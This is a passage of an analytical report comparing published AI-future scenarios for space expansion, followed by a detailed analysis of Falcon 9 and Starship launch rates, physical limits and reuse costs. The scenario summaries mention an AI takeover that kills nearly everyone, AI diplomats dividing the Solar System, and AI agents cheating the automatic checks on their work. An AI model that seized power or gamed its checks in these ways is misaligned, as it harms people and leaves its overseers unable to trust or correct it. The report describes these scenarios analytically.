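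Another reader checked the 2055 date. Mars has a surface of about 55 million square miles, so one square mile of factories would need about 25 doublings to cover it. A doubling time of about a year seemed reasonable for technology slightly better than today's. At that rate, the factories would have to cover about 210 square miles by the end of 2037 to cover Mars by 2055. If they grew as fast as the robots on Earth, they would finish about ten years before 2055, so the author seems to expect slower growth on Mars.

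The second reader still thought 2055 was much too late. He argued that a superintelligence would invent machines that multiply like grass or algae, doubling in a week or less, and he expected a robot economy of this kind within a year or two. The author replied that after 2028 raw intelligence is no longer the bottleneck, and that even very clever AIs sometimes need expensive experiments. This disagreement matters more than the choice between Moon and Mars, because at one doubling a week, 25 doublings take about six months.

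### Endings that stay on Earth

In mid-2025 three other writers published a scenario that opens in December 1972, as the last Apollo crew leaves the Moon, and in which nobody walks on another world again. Its AIs can eventually do almost anything that most people can do on a computer, but they never get beyond roughly the level of a very able person, because higher intelligence needs more computing power than anyone can build. Researchers try other designs and run into the same limit.

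A ceiling on intelligence doesn't by itself keep industry on Earth, since Binder's fast-growing economy needs only robots as capable as human workers. One reader similarly objected that AIs of ordinary ability could still advance technology, and that engineers had already sketched an interstellar probe, Project Daedalus, in the 1970s.

The second assumption is that people would want to stay at home, because machines meet every need, AI-made entertainment is close to irresistible, and ambition fades. A reader doubted this too, arguing that a few religious communities with large families would soon outnumber everyone else. One of the writers replied that such families would become much rarer without disappearing, and put the chance of a massive fall in population at about 70 percent if the rest of the scenario came true. But even a small group with its own robot factories could go to space,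 so this ending requires nearly everyone to lose interest in going.

In the Plateau scenario of CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, training data runs short, AI agents learn to cheat the automatic checks on their work, and AI ends up doing useful but narrow jobs. A robot economy like those in the other endings never starts, because no AI is capable of running one.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040, while industry keeps growing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes economic growth "roughly doubling every year" and only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. If this means that output doubles yearly, and the doubling started in 2033, the economy would be 128 times as large by 2040. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world that already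 had the factories, and mass launch could follow very soon.

One reader doubted that the buildout could go so fast, because much of the later growth in computing depends on robots reliably building power plants, chip factories and mines in places they have never seen. The reader asked what would happen if investment fell for several years or if capable robots came long after capable software. The same question applies to *AI 2027*, which allows about two years for the whole process.

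### The endings side by side

The table leaves out *AI 2040*, since its dates belong to a plan. The last column counts from the year of superhuman AI.

| Scenario | Superhuman AI | First space step | Largest structure or settlement in space | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | By mid-2028 | Robots spread through the Solar System, from mid-2030 | Rings of satellites around the Sun, trillions of tons, 2035 | 2 to the first step, 7 to the rings |
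| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | February to April 2028 | Rockets launch in large numbers, around 2030 | Settled and terraformed worlds, undated | 2 to the first step, then undated |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fast branch | Summer 2033 | Self-copying probes, undated | Galaxies turned into simulation material, undated | About 100 to the conversion of the Solar System |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow branch | April to June 2035 | Expansion into space, undated | Terraformed Mars and settled galaxies, undated | Undated |
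| Mars scenario, early 2025 | 2028 for coding, mathematics and AI research | Nuclear rockets to Mars, by 2035 | Factories covering Mars, expected by 2055 | 7 to the first step, 27 to full cover |
| Earthbound scenario, mid-2025 | Never | None | None | None |

Only the race ending and the Mars scenario give a year for a large structure, and their dates are twenty years apart. Both reach superhuman AI in the same year. Most of the difference comes from how soon robots become numerous. The Mars scenario has fewer than 100 million robots in 2033, while in *AI 2027* robots have already filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030.

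Agreement among these endings is also weaker evidence than it looks. Dean worked on *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo commented on Dean's own story, and the earthbound scenario responded to the *AI 2027* team's call for alternative timelines. People who read and comment on each other's work may well make the same mistake about rockets.

None of the endings in the table puts data centers in Earth orbit. In the slowdown ending, chips in existing data centers on the ground are replaced under the treaty, and in the slow branch of Dean's story, computing power grows along with China's robots. The closest thing to computing in space is the simulation material in his fast branch, which is far from the Earth and which only the AI uses.

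The scenarios give more attention to who owns space than to transport. In the slowdown ending, two AIs divide the resources of space. In Dean's scenario, the Chinese government takes nine out of ten galaxies, and in the Mars scenario, AI diplomats split the Solar System. *AI 2040* has a supplement on governing space. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that the epilogue would turn the distribution of wealth before AGI into permanent property rights over cosmic resources. It otherwise describes that future as one to be grateful for, and ranks it between the 95th and 99th percentile of how well things might go.

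## Falcon 9 and Starship: how much mass reaches orbit, and how fast that grows

Any ending that reaches space needs a launch industry much larger than today's. Rocket launches are hard to hide, so outsiders can measure the industry's current size fairly exactly, unlike most quantities in these stories.

### Launches and tonnage up to 2026

There were 223 orbital launch attempts worldwide in 2023, 259 in 2024 and a record 329 in 2025, according to Universe Magazine's *Confirmation of space trends*. Of the 2025 attempts, 321 reached orbit or came very close, according to Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*, which uses the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's records. AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026) gives a total of 324 for 2025, which leaves out five Starship tests that SpaceX never meant to reach orbit.

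Mass is harder to count than launches. SpaceX reports 2,213 tons for 2025 in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and claims more than 80 percent of the world's mass to orbit in every year since 2023. That share depends on the estimate of the world total. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* estimates 2,700 tons of spacecraft for 2025, which would put SpaceX's share at 82 percent. McDowell's *Satellite statistics*, on his website Jonathan's Space Pages, gives 3,194 tons, which would lower the share to 69 percent (own arithmetic here and in the rest of this section). But McDowell probably credits SpaceX's flights with more mass than SpaceX does, since his total for American payloads alone is about 500 tons above SpaceX's figure and other American rockets carried little. The difference hardly matters for a test based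 on doublings, because the two world totals are only a quarter of a doubling apart.

| Year | Launch attempts worldwide | SpaceX launches | SpaceX mass to orbit (tons) | Tons per SpaceX launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 223 | 98 | 1,210 | 12.3 |
| 2024 | 259 | 138 | 1,699 | 12.3 |
| 2025 | 329 | 170 | 2,213 | 13.0 |
| 2026, first three quarters | | 113 | 1,517 | 13.4 |

The average flight carried only slightly more each year, so nearly all the growth came from flying more often. Most of those flights used Falcon 9, a rocket whose lower stage lands and flies again while the upper stage is lost. Falcon 9 made about 25 flights in 2020 and 165 in 2025:

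log₂(165 / 25) ≈ 2.7 doublings in 60 months, or one every 22 months

Growth in SpaceX's yearly launches was already slowing before 2025. Launches rose by 61 percent in 2023, 41 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025. At 23 percent a year, they take 40 months to double.

SpaceX's launch numbers fell in 2026. The company made 113 launches carrying 1,517 tons in the first three quarters, according to *Первый коммерческий старт Starship, 113 запусков ракет, 11 100 спутников* (2026). At that pace it would launch about 2,020 tons in the full year, 9 percent less than in 2025. Falcon 9 made its 116th flight of the year on October 23, and Dinner (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starlink satellites from California as Falcon 9 cadence slows*, expected just under 150 by the end of December. Jonathan's Space Pages lists 226 launch attempts worldwide, 121 of them American, in a running total that probably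 dates from about September.

SpaceX chose this slowdown. It is moving its Starlink internet satellites to the larger Starship and has stopped launching them on Falcon 9 from Florida. In October it also suspended all other Falcon 9 launches there for about six weeks to prepare for Starship's first Florida flight, according to *Первый в истории запуск Starship из Флориды пройдёт по уникальному сценарию* (2026). So the fall in 2026 isn't evidence that Falcon 9 had reached a physical limit.

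The 22-month doubling depends partly on conditions specific to Falcon 9, though. Nearly three quarters of its flights in 2025 carried Starlinks (Wall 2026, *SpaceX launches Falcon 9 Starlink mission*), so the launch rate mostly followed the number of satellites SpaceX wanted to launch. A robot economy could create demand for far more launches. On the other hand, Falcon 9 in 2020 was a ten-year-old design that had been landing for more than four years, and Starship has had much less time to mature.

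### Starship from 2025 to December 2026

Starship consists of a booster called Super Heavy, with 33 engines, and an upper stage called the Ship, with six. SpaceX intends to recover both by catching them with two mechanical arms on the launch tower. SpaceX designed the current version, V3, to carry 100 tons to low orbit with both stages returning, and plans later versions that carry twice as much.

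Starship first flew in 2023, and its launch tower first caught a booster in October 2024. On January 16, 2025, the tower caught a second booster, but the Ship stopped sending data and broke up about eight and a half minutes after lift-off (Wattles and Strickland, *SpaceX executes second-ever ‘chopsticks’ booster catch but Starship spacecraft is lost*, 2025). Elon Musk suspected a leak of oxygen and fuel just above the engine compartment. The next Ship, in March, also exploded on the way up. Wreckage from both fell toward the Atlantic, according to KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026).

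V3 first flew on Flight 12, on May 22, 2026. Several booster engines failed during the return, and the booster hit the sea at almost 1,500 kilometers per hour, according to The Space Review. The Ship also lost an engine early, but the other five compensated by burning for about a minute longer than planned. The Ship released 20 dummy satellites and came down under control in the Indian Ocean.

Flight 13 followed on July 24. Only five of the booster's 13 landing engines lit, and the booster hit the Gulf hard. All six of the Ship's engines worked, one restarted in space, and the Ship stayed in one piece after splashdown, according to Sibnet.ru's *SpaceX провела испытательный полет корабля Starship*.

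On September 28, Flight 14 became the first Starship flight to reach orbit. SpaceX had deliberately kept the previous 13 flights suborbital (Spaceflight Now, *SpaceX to launch first Starlink V3 satellites to orbit on Starship*, 2026). Flight 14 put 26 working Starlink satellites into orbit. SpaceX didn't try to recover either stage.

Flight 15 lifted off on November 13 with another 26 satellites, and this time SpaceX meant to catch both stages. The Ship circled the Earth 14 times in about 22.5 hours, and on November 14 the tower caught it, the first time SpaceX had recovered an upper stage. SpaceX had already lost the booster. Its burn back toward Texas ended early after a low-fuel alarm, which left it out of position for a catch. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports that the booster's guidance system then steered it offshore, where its self-destruct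 system fired after the landing burn. *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' landing catch* reported that SpaceX had blamed a guidance problem during the flight. SpaceX was still investigating why the fuel ran low.

As of December 1, neither SpaceX nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, had published a date or launch pad for Starship Flight 16, according to Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026). Three days later, *Два Starship, два космодрома и ловля обеих ступеней* (2026) gave a tentative mid-December date for launching Flight 16 from Texas, with Flight 17 to follow from Florida. In October, SpaceX had planned to launch Flight 16 from Florida.

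### What Starship has yet to do

The closest precedent for the Ship catch is probably Falcon 9's first booster landing, in December 2015. SpaceX first reused a Falcon booster in 2017 and didn't reach 165 flights a year until 2025, ten years after that landing. Starship could well progress faster, because SpaceX now knows how to run a fleet of reusable rockets. It has also recovered three boosters of Starship's first version and flown two of them again (Dinner, 2026, *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*). But it has not recovered a V3 booster or flown any Ship twice.

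Reflying a Ship matters more than catching one. A Ship returns from orbit at more than twice the speed of a typical Falcon booster, so it has to shed more than four times as much energy per kilogram. Flight 15 showed that a heat shield can survive this once, but not how many tiles technicians will have to replace before the Ship flies again. SpaceX still lists a durable, reusable heat shield among its unsolved problems.

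Turnaround is also unproven. Flights 12 to 15 came 63, 66 and 46 days apart, each with a new booster and a new Ship. They didn't carry full loads. SpaceX expects to fit up to 60 of the new Starlinks on one Starship. If 60 satellites weigh the full 100 tons, the 26 on each orbital flight weighed about 43 tons.

To fly to the Moon or Mars, a Ship must refuel in orbit. It has to dock with another Ship and take on propellants that boil at very low temperatures while in weightlessness, where liquids don't settle at the bottom of a tank. No two Starships have tried this. George Sowers, a rocket engineer interviewed in Scientific American's *SpaceX’s targeted $1.75-trillion valuation rests on engineering that hasn’t happened yet*, thinks refueling is possible but doubts that SpaceX can soon do it cheaply and often enough, because a lunar mission may need 14 refuelings.

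Scenario endings depend on refueling once industry leaves Earth. Without it, Starship can put many satellites into low orbit, but it can't deliver the first mines and factories to another world.

### A million tons a year

SpaceX's launch target is the most ambitious that any operator has put in a legal filing. It wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing satellites a year, which it says would require thousands of launches carrying about a million tons to orbit annually. It gives no year for reaching that rate, though it expects to launch the first of these satellites as early as 2028.

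A million tons is about 450 times what SpaceX launched in 2025. Jonathan's Space Pages puts the payload mass of all launches in history at about 45,800 tons, including the Space Shuttle orbiters. At the target rate, SpaceX would launch that much every 17 days.

Launching a million tons a year takes about 6,700 flights at 150 tons each, or one every 79 minutes. At Starship V3's 100 tons per flight, it takes 10,000 flights, or one every 53 minutes. If a later Starship carries 200 tons, 5,000 flights are enough.

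The time needed to get there at Falcon 9's past rate of growth again depends on the starting point. The table assumes 150 tons a flight and one doubling every 22 months.

| Starting point | Growth needed | Doublings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's mass to orbit in 2025 (2,213 tons) | 452-fold | 8.8 | 16 years |
| SpaceX's 170 launches in 2025, if every one were a full Starship | 39-fold | 5.3 | 10 years |
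| Starship's four flights from May to November 2026 | 1,667-fold | 10.7 | 20 years |

The 16-year estimate, counted from 2025, leads to the early 2040s. It assumes that mass to orbit grows smoothly, but switching from 13 tons a flight to 150 would supply three and a half of the nine doublings at once. That favors the 10-year estimate, but those 10 years start only when Starship flies as often as Falcon 9 did in 2025. Starting from Starship's actual flight rate gives 20 years, which is probably too long, since a new rocket that works can easily go from four flights a year to 20. A date around 2040 seems reasonable if Starship becomes reliable soon and growth continues at Falcon 9's average pace for a decade or more, though Falcon 9's own growth did not hold that pace for that long.

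SpaceX's schedule is much faster. Leaked documents suggest a crewed Moon landing by September 2028, and Scientific American reports that this would require a Starship launch every four and a half hours by that year. Reaching that rate, about 1,950 flights a year, would take nearly nine doublings from 2026, or one every 2.7 months for two years. McDowell expects SpaceX to make the rocket work, but more slowly than some of its fans think.

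Even a million tons a year is tiny compared with the scale of construction in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Launching a trillion tons at that rate would take a million years. The target is more relevant to the earlier step, when rockets carry the first equipment to a place where machines can multiply. Landing a million tons on the Moon would take 60,000 flights, or six years at 10,000 flights a year, and the race ending allows only five years for everything from the takeover to the rings.

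### Factories, propellant and pads

How far the robots and special economic zones of the scenarios would speed up rocket launches depends on what holds the launch rate down.

Factory output is the easiest limit to remove. If SpaceX threw away every Starship, 6,700 flights a year would use up 260,000 engines. If each stage lasted 36 flights, as many as one Falcon 9 booster had made by October 2026, SpaceX would need only about 185 new boosters, 185 new Ships and 7,200 engines a year. It already built about 165 Falcon upper stages for its flights in 2025, though these are much smaller. Either robot labor or more money could remove this limit almost completely. In the third quarter of 2026, $16.4 billion of SpaceX's $19.6 billion in capital spending went to AI, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026).

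Getting enough propellant to the launch sites is a problem at this scale. The booster alone holds about 3,600 tons of liquid oxygen and methane, based on the figure of 8 million pounds in CBS News' *SpaceX launches milestone Starship flight to demonstrate full reusability of orbit-class rocket*, and the full rocket holds about 5,000. Delivering that by road would take 250 truckloads per flight, or more than 4,500 a day at the target rate. SpaceX therefore expects to build plants beside its launch sites to separate oxygen from the air and liquefy methane.

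Launching a million tons a year to orbit would use around 7 million tons of methane, about a quarter of a percent of the world's natural gas output. Assuming half a kilowatt-hour per kilogram, making the oxygen would take roughly 1.5 gigawatts of continuous electric power, slightly less than the 1.7-gigawatt capacity of SpaceX's data centers in September 2026. Robots could build all of this. Gas reserves become a serious limit only for targets like the trillion tons in the race ending.

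Launch pads fall further short of the target. Tesla Mag reports that the FAA completed an environmental study in January 2026 for up to 44 Starship launches a year from a pad in Florida, and is now reviewing up to 100 a year at the Texas site. At 150 tons each, those 144 launches could carry about 21,600 tons a year, nearly ten times SpaceX's total for 2025 but only 2 percent of the million-ton target. If each pad could launch once a day, SpaceX would need 18 or 19 pads in constant use to reach the target, and more to cover repairs.

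Robots can pour concrete, and a zone can be exempted from the limit of 44 or 100, but the noise would remain. A returning booster sends a loud sonic boom across the nearby resort island of South Padre, and at the target rate residents would hear one every hour or so. That pushes the pads toward deserts, empty coasts or platforms at sea, where everything, including the propellant plants, would have to be built from scratch. A government that cared about speed could accept this, as governments did with wartime shipyards.

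### Turnaround and the rules for flying

The number of Ships the fleet needs depends on turnaround time. If each Ship flew once a week, about 130 could carry a million tons a year. At one flight a month, it would take more than 550. The Earth's rotation also sets a minimum turnaround time, regardless of labor. As the Earth turns beneath a Ship's orbit, the launch site passes under its path only once or twice a day. A Ship in low orbit therefore often has to wait most of a day to come home, and Flight 15 took 22.5 hours. Adding Ships to the fleet easily makes up for this delay.

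Robots could inspect heat-shield tiles and swap engines around the clock, and permits do little to limit that work. But if the tiles crack on every flight, someone has to design better ones and test them in real reentries. More workers can test several designs in parallel if there are enough rockets to fly them.

Licensing slows Starship today. Current FAA rules don't allow a Ship to return to its launch site without a waiver, and after several test flights, including the twelfth, the agency required an investigation before the next launch, as SpaceX tells investors. The study for Florida doesn't guarantee a license either. A special economic zone would remove these delays by definition, but engineers would still have to find out why a rocket failed, which takes some of the same weeks. The gaps between the flights of 2026 were about two months at most, so even abolishing the paperwork would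 probably gain a factor of a few, while the target needs a factor of more than a thousand.

### Aircraft, satellites and the upper atmosphere

Launches can harm or disrupt people outside the launch site, and a zone's exemption from permits makes this worse. At least 20 airliners diverted or changed course to avoid debris when the Ship broke up in January 2025, according to Universe Today's *SpaceX Catches Booster But Loses Ship in Starship Test Flight*. At the target rate, about 18 rockets would launch and 18 Ships would return each day. If one flight in 200 failed, a very good record for a rocket, there would be 33 failures a year. Robot labor would not directly reduce this problem, but better rockets and remote launch sites would, and a government could close the airspace around those sites. Danger to airliners would not limit launches in scenarios where an AI has already killed nearly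 everyone.

Debris is harder to avoid because all operators share the same orbits. At the end of 2025 the catalog listed 32,214 objects in orbit or beyond, including 14,300 active payloads, according to McDowell's figures in Aviation Week. That year, Starlink's fleet of fewer than 10,000 satellites made more than 1,000 maneuvers a day to avoid collisions. The million-ton target could involve up to a million satellites. Close approaches grow roughly with the square of the number of satellites, so a fleet 100 times as large in the same band of orbits would have about 10,000 times as many close approaches and need some 10 million maneuvers a day. Spreading the satellites over more altitudes would greatly reduce that number.

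Software can handle very many maneuvers, but only for satellites that still respond. If 1 percent of a million satellites failed in orbit, 10,000 would be uncontrolled, about as many as the whole Starlink fleet today. McDowell calls such failures "space mines" in Scientific American. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, points out that SpaceX lowered some 4,500 Starlinks to make collisions less likely and asks how it would keep a million safe. Robotic tugs might help by removing dead satellites, but nobody has done this in large numbers. Solar collectors orbiting the Sun would mostly avoid the problem, although the rockets carrying them would still have to pass through low orbit.

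The least understood limit is the effect on the upper atmosphere. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (Revell et al., 2025) modeled the ozone layer in 2030 with 2,040 launches a year. In the model, ozone thinned by about 0.3 percent on average over most of the globe and by 3.9 percent over Antarctica in spring. The causes were soot, which most rocket fuels produce, and chlorine from solid-fuel rockets.

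Their result doesn't scale directly to Starship, which burns no solid fuel and so emits no chlorine. Its methane fuel also burns more cleanly than kerosene. But Starship is several times heavier than most rockets in use, the target is more than three times the number of launches in their model, and measurements of soot from large methane engines are scarce. Starship could be better or worse for ozone than the modeled fleet.

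Satellites also pollute when they burn up on reentry, because their aluminum turns into fine aluminum oxide particles that can stay aloft for years. Maloney and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Potential Atmospheric Accumulation and Radiative Impact of the Coming Increase in Satellite Reentry Frequency*, modeled the release of 10,000 tons of these particles a year, which they consider plausible by 2040. In the model, temperatures in parts of the middle and upper atmosphere changed by up to 1.5°C, and the winds that circle the Antarctic in winter slowed by about a tenth.

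If SpaceX launched a million tons of satellites every year and let them burn up when they wore out, a million tons a year would eventually reenter. If a tenth of that mass became aluminum oxide, the atmosphere would receive 100,000 tons of it a year, ten times the amount in the model. Using robots or waiving permits would not change this chemistry. Operators could build satellites with less aluminum, push them into higher orbits, or return them to Earth in Ships that would otherwise come back empty. Returning them would be the cleanest option but also the slowest, because each Ship would have to visit dozens of dead satellites before it could land and fly again.

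## Space Shuttle, Falcon 9 and Starship: what reuse does to the cost of launch

To meet its million-ton target, SpaceX needs much cheaper launches as well as many more of them. Falcon 9 customers pay roughly $4,000 per kilogram. At that price, launching a million tons a year would cost about $4 trillion (calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named). SpaceX expects full reuse to remove most of that cost, and NASA expected much the same of the Space Shuttle.

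### The cost of a reusable launch

cost per kilogram = (build cost / number of flights + repair + operations + propellant) / payload

Repair covers the work on the rocket between flights, and operations covers the launch pad, its staff and the handling of cargo. In a two-stage rocket, each stage has its own build cost and number of flights.

Suppose a rocket costs $100 million to build, carries 100 tons per flight and needs $10 million for repairs, operations and propellant each time it flies. If it flies once, the cost is $1,100 per kilogram. Ten flights bring this down to $200, a hundred to $110 and a thousand to $101. The first nine reuses save $900 per kilogram, while the next ninety save only $90. To lower the cost much further, the operator has to cut the $10 million or carry more per flight.

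Part of the operations bill is also fixed, so a rocket that flies rarely is expensive even if it never wears out.

### The Space Shuttle

At a NASA symposium in October 1969, a speaker said the Shuttle would need a reusable heat shield that required minimal refurbishment and a checkout system that kept maintenance cheap. The speaker thought the checkout system might be the harder of the two. According to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of the program's origins, NASA manager George Mueller was then aiming for $1 million to $2.5 million a flight, or $44 to $110 per kilogram in the dollars of the time.

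NASA also commissioned an economic forecast. Heiss and Morgenstern (1972), in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, assumed 514 or 624 flights between 1979 and 1990 (about 43 or 52 a year). They compared designs that cost from $4.5 million to over $15 million per launch in 1970 dollars, and considered up to about $10 million justifiable. They concluded that a partly reusable Shuttle would pay for itself at 25 to 30 flights a year.

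Their figures also explain why NASA didn't build a fully reusable shuttle. It would have cost only $4.6 million per flight, but $12.8 billion to develop and equip, compared with $7.5 billion for a design that discarded its fuel tank. If the design with the discarded tank cost $10 million per flight, full reuse would save $2.8 billion over 514 flights, about half of the extra $5.3 billion in upfront costs.

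The policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. told Michigan Public (2011) that the Shuttle flew about four times a year at an average cost of about $1.5 billion per flight. He contrasted this with an early promise of 48 flights a year at a marginal cost of about $15 million each. *Total Cost of NASA's Space Shuttle Program* gives his average without the program's lifetime costs as $1.2 billion. At $1.5 billion, a flight with a full load of about 25 tons cost $60,000 per kilogram.

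Pielke's contrast overstates the miss, because it compares the cost of one more flight with the average cost of all flights. In fiscal 1993 NASA estimated that dropping one flight would save $44.4 million, according to *Space Transportation*, a report by the US government's auditors at GAO. That is about $12 million in 1970 dollars, within the range of the forecast. But NASA also said that, at eight or nine flights a year, fixed costs made up about 90 percent of a flight's operations cost, which implies a total of about $440 million per flight.

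Building the orbiters, the winged craft that carried the crew, accounted for little of the Shuttle's cost per flight. Five orbiters made 135 flights, an average of 27 each. At the $300 million apiece that Heiss and Morgenstern expected, each flight's share was about $60 million in 2010 dollars, or 4 percent of Pielke's average cost per flight. Even if the orbiters cost three times as much, that share would be only about 12 percent, so reuse did keep this term of the formula small.

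Repairs between flights used up the money the Shuttle saved through reuse. Each orbiter had about 24,000 heat-shield tiles, nearly all of different shapes, which technicians inspected by hand after every landing. They also routinely removed the main engines. NASA had planned to relaunch an orbiter about two weeks after it landed, but the shortest gap between two launches of the same orbiter was 54 days. NASA had to employ thousands of skilled people all year for this work, and because repairs were slow, it had to spread that cost over few flights.

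If the same permanent staff could have handled 48 flights a year, the average cost per flight would have fallen from about $440 million to $115 million, still about three times the $10 million limit, adjusted for inflation. Meeting that limit would also have required much less work per flight.

### Falcon 9

SpaceX began by reusing the booster, the easier stage, which comes back at a much lower speed than an orbiter and needs no tiles. By the end of March 2026, previously flown Falcon 9 boosters had carried over 540 of the company's roughly 650 orbital launches, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The record holder, B1067, returned for the 35th time on June 8, according to Jones, Arredondo and colleagues (2026) of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government. SpaceX originally designed this version of the booster for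 ten flights.

Booster repair seems cheap. The investment newsletter longyield puts it at roughly $250,000 per flight, and even ten times that would be small beside the price of a launch.

If a new Falcon 9 booster costs $30 million (an assumed round figure), its cost per launch is $3 million after ten flights and $0.8 million after 36. Flying boosters more times can therefore save very little more. SpaceX still has to build a new upper stage for every flight, and that stage is now probably the largest single item in the cost of one more flight.

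SpaceX doesn't publish that cost. SmallSat News (2026) reports an outside estimate of $13.7 million per launch, against a list price of $74 million, while longyield puts the cost at under $28 million. It can't be determined from the company's accounts. As the blog Live in the Future points out, SpaceX books no revenue for launching its own Starlinks and adds the launch costs to the value of the satellites. Dividing the space division's 2025 revenue of $4.1 billion by all 170 launches gives $24 million, which is neither the cost nor the price of a launch.

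At the 2025 average load of 13 tons, the two estimates come to about $1,050 and $2,150 per kilogram. The list price comes to about $4,200 per kilogram at the 17.5 tons that a reusable Falcon 9 can carry.

Customers have seen little of the saving from reuse, which has mainly gone to SpaceX's profit margin and to Starlink. SpaceX's prospectus cites a NASA estimate that Falcon 9 cut launch costs from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to about $2,700. It dates this drop to the rocket's first version in 2010, five years before any booster landed. The $2,700 figure fits a price of $62 million and the 23-ton capacity of later Falcons, which assumes that SpaceX throws the whole rocket away. So the large fall in price came from building rockets more cheaply, not from reusing them.

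### Forethought's estimates for Starship

*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the research group Forethought, estimates what Starship would cost at different levels of reuse. It assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build, with $60 million for the booster and $30 million for the Ship.

| Case | Booster flights | Ship flights | Build cost per flight | Repair, operations and propellant | Payload (tons) | Cost per kilogram |
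|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reused | 1 | 1 | $90M | $5M | 200 | $475 |
| Booster reused | 10 | 1 | $36M | $5M | 180 | $228 |
| Early full reuse | 10 | 10 | $9M | $5M | 150 | $93 |
| Reuse like Falcon's | 25 | 25 | $3.6M | $4M | 150 | $51 |
| Better than Falcon | 50 | 50 | $1.8M | $3M | 150 | $32 |
| Most optimistic | 100 | 100 | $0.9M | $2M | 150 | $19 |

Forethought estimates a minimum launch cost of about $13 per kilogram, based on $900,000 of propellant and perhaps $1.1 million of ground operations per flight. The $19 estimate in the last row includes the same $2 million total for everything except building the rocket, so it leaves nothing for repair, while the $93 estimate leaves $3 million per flight.

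"Reuse like Falcon's" is also a little optimistic, because Forethought gives 33 reuses as Falcon's record but about 15 as typical. If each Starship stage flew 15 times, with $5 million of other costs, launch would cost $73 per kilogram.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the Ship and its heat shield, which Elon Musk has called the "biggest remaining problem". The next table recalculates the $51 row for different numbers of Ship flights, keeping the booster at 25. The last two columns add the cost of extra heat-shield repairs to every flight.

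| Flights per Ship | No extra repair | $5M extra per flight | $20M extra per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $143 | $176 | $276 |
| 5 | $83 | $116 | $216 |
| 10 | $63 | $96 | $196 |
| 25 | $51 | $84 | $184 |
| 100 | $45 | $78 | $178 |

If repairs are cheap, most of the savings from reuse come in the first five or ten flights. But a Ship that flies 100 times and needs $20 million of repairs each time costs more per kilogram than one that flies only twice and needs none. The Shuttle orbiters also needed expensive repairs between flights. A Ship must land reliably too, because if it crashes on one landing in ten, it will make only about ten flights on average, however durable its tiles are.

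Jones and colleagues are less optimistic than Forethought about the costs that recur on every flight. Their three hypothetical scenarios for a Starship that carries 150 tons and flies ten times give running costs of $233, $133 and $67 per kilogram once the rocket's build cost is paid off. Spreading the build cost over the ten flights raises these figures to about $300, $200 and $100. Most of the gap with Forethought's $93 comes from maintenance, ground support and propellant, which Jones and colleagues put at $10 million to $35 million per flight and Forethought at $5 million. Neither estimate can be based on experience with a reused Ship.

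Starship's payload could also be smaller than the 150 tons Forethought assumes. At Starship V3's 100 tons, the estimate of $93 per kilogram becomes $140 and the estimate of $51 becomes $76. Without Ship reuse, the satellite analyst Tim Farrar thinks a launch might cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 per kilogram, according to *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026). That is more than four times Forethought's figure for the same case.

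Forethought assumes the same cost per flight regardless of how many flights there are in a year. If the factories, pads and permanent staff cost $1 billion a year, a third of what SpaceX spent on developing Starship in 2025, they would add $67 per kilogram at 100 flights a year and 150 tons a flight. That is more than the whole $51 estimate. At 1,000 flights a year, they would add $7. SpaceX flew Starship only five times in 2025, against a target of 25, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* (2026).

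SpaceX says it aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 percent from the historical average, which means $185 per kilogram or less. This target is less ambitious than the costs in the lower half of Forethought's table. With Forethought's build and operating costs, ten flights per booster and a 100-ton payload, a Ship would have to fly four times to reach $185 per kilogram.

### What free labor would change

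A robot economy would lower the costs of building, repairing and operating rockets, because most of that money ends up as wages at SpaceX or its suppliers. It would lower the cost of propellant less, because propellant takes a lot of energy to make.

Wages are very roughly 60 percent of national income in rich countries. If robot labor were free but factories, machines and materials cost the same as before, costs other than propellant might fall by about 60 percent. If robots also made the machines and mined the materials, those costs might fall by 90 percent. The table applies these cuts to Forethought's $51 case, again with 25 flights per booster and 150 tons of payload.

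| Flights per Ship | Forethought's costs | 60 percent lower | 90 percent lower | Everything free except propellant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $243 | $101 | $30 | $6 |
| 5 | $83 | $37 | $14 | $6 |
| 25 | $51 | $24 | $10 | $6 |

With costs 90 percent lower, launch would come to $30 per kilogram even if every Ship were thrown away after one flight. That is less than Forethought expects with human labor and 25 flights per Ship. AI-run industry could therefore start launching in large numbers before anyone had solved the problem with the heat shield tiles, which helps the scenarios. It would need about one ton of new Ship for every ton of cargo, so even a million tons of cargo a year would take a negligible share of world steel production.

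The $6 for propellant could fall too if robots built the gas wells, air-separation plants and power stations, but each launch would still need the same energy. The methane in one Starship contains about 14 gigawatt-hours, and making the oxygen takes about another two. That is over 100 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of payload, about eleven times the energy the kilogram gains by reaching orbit. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, the energy would cost about $1 per kilogram.

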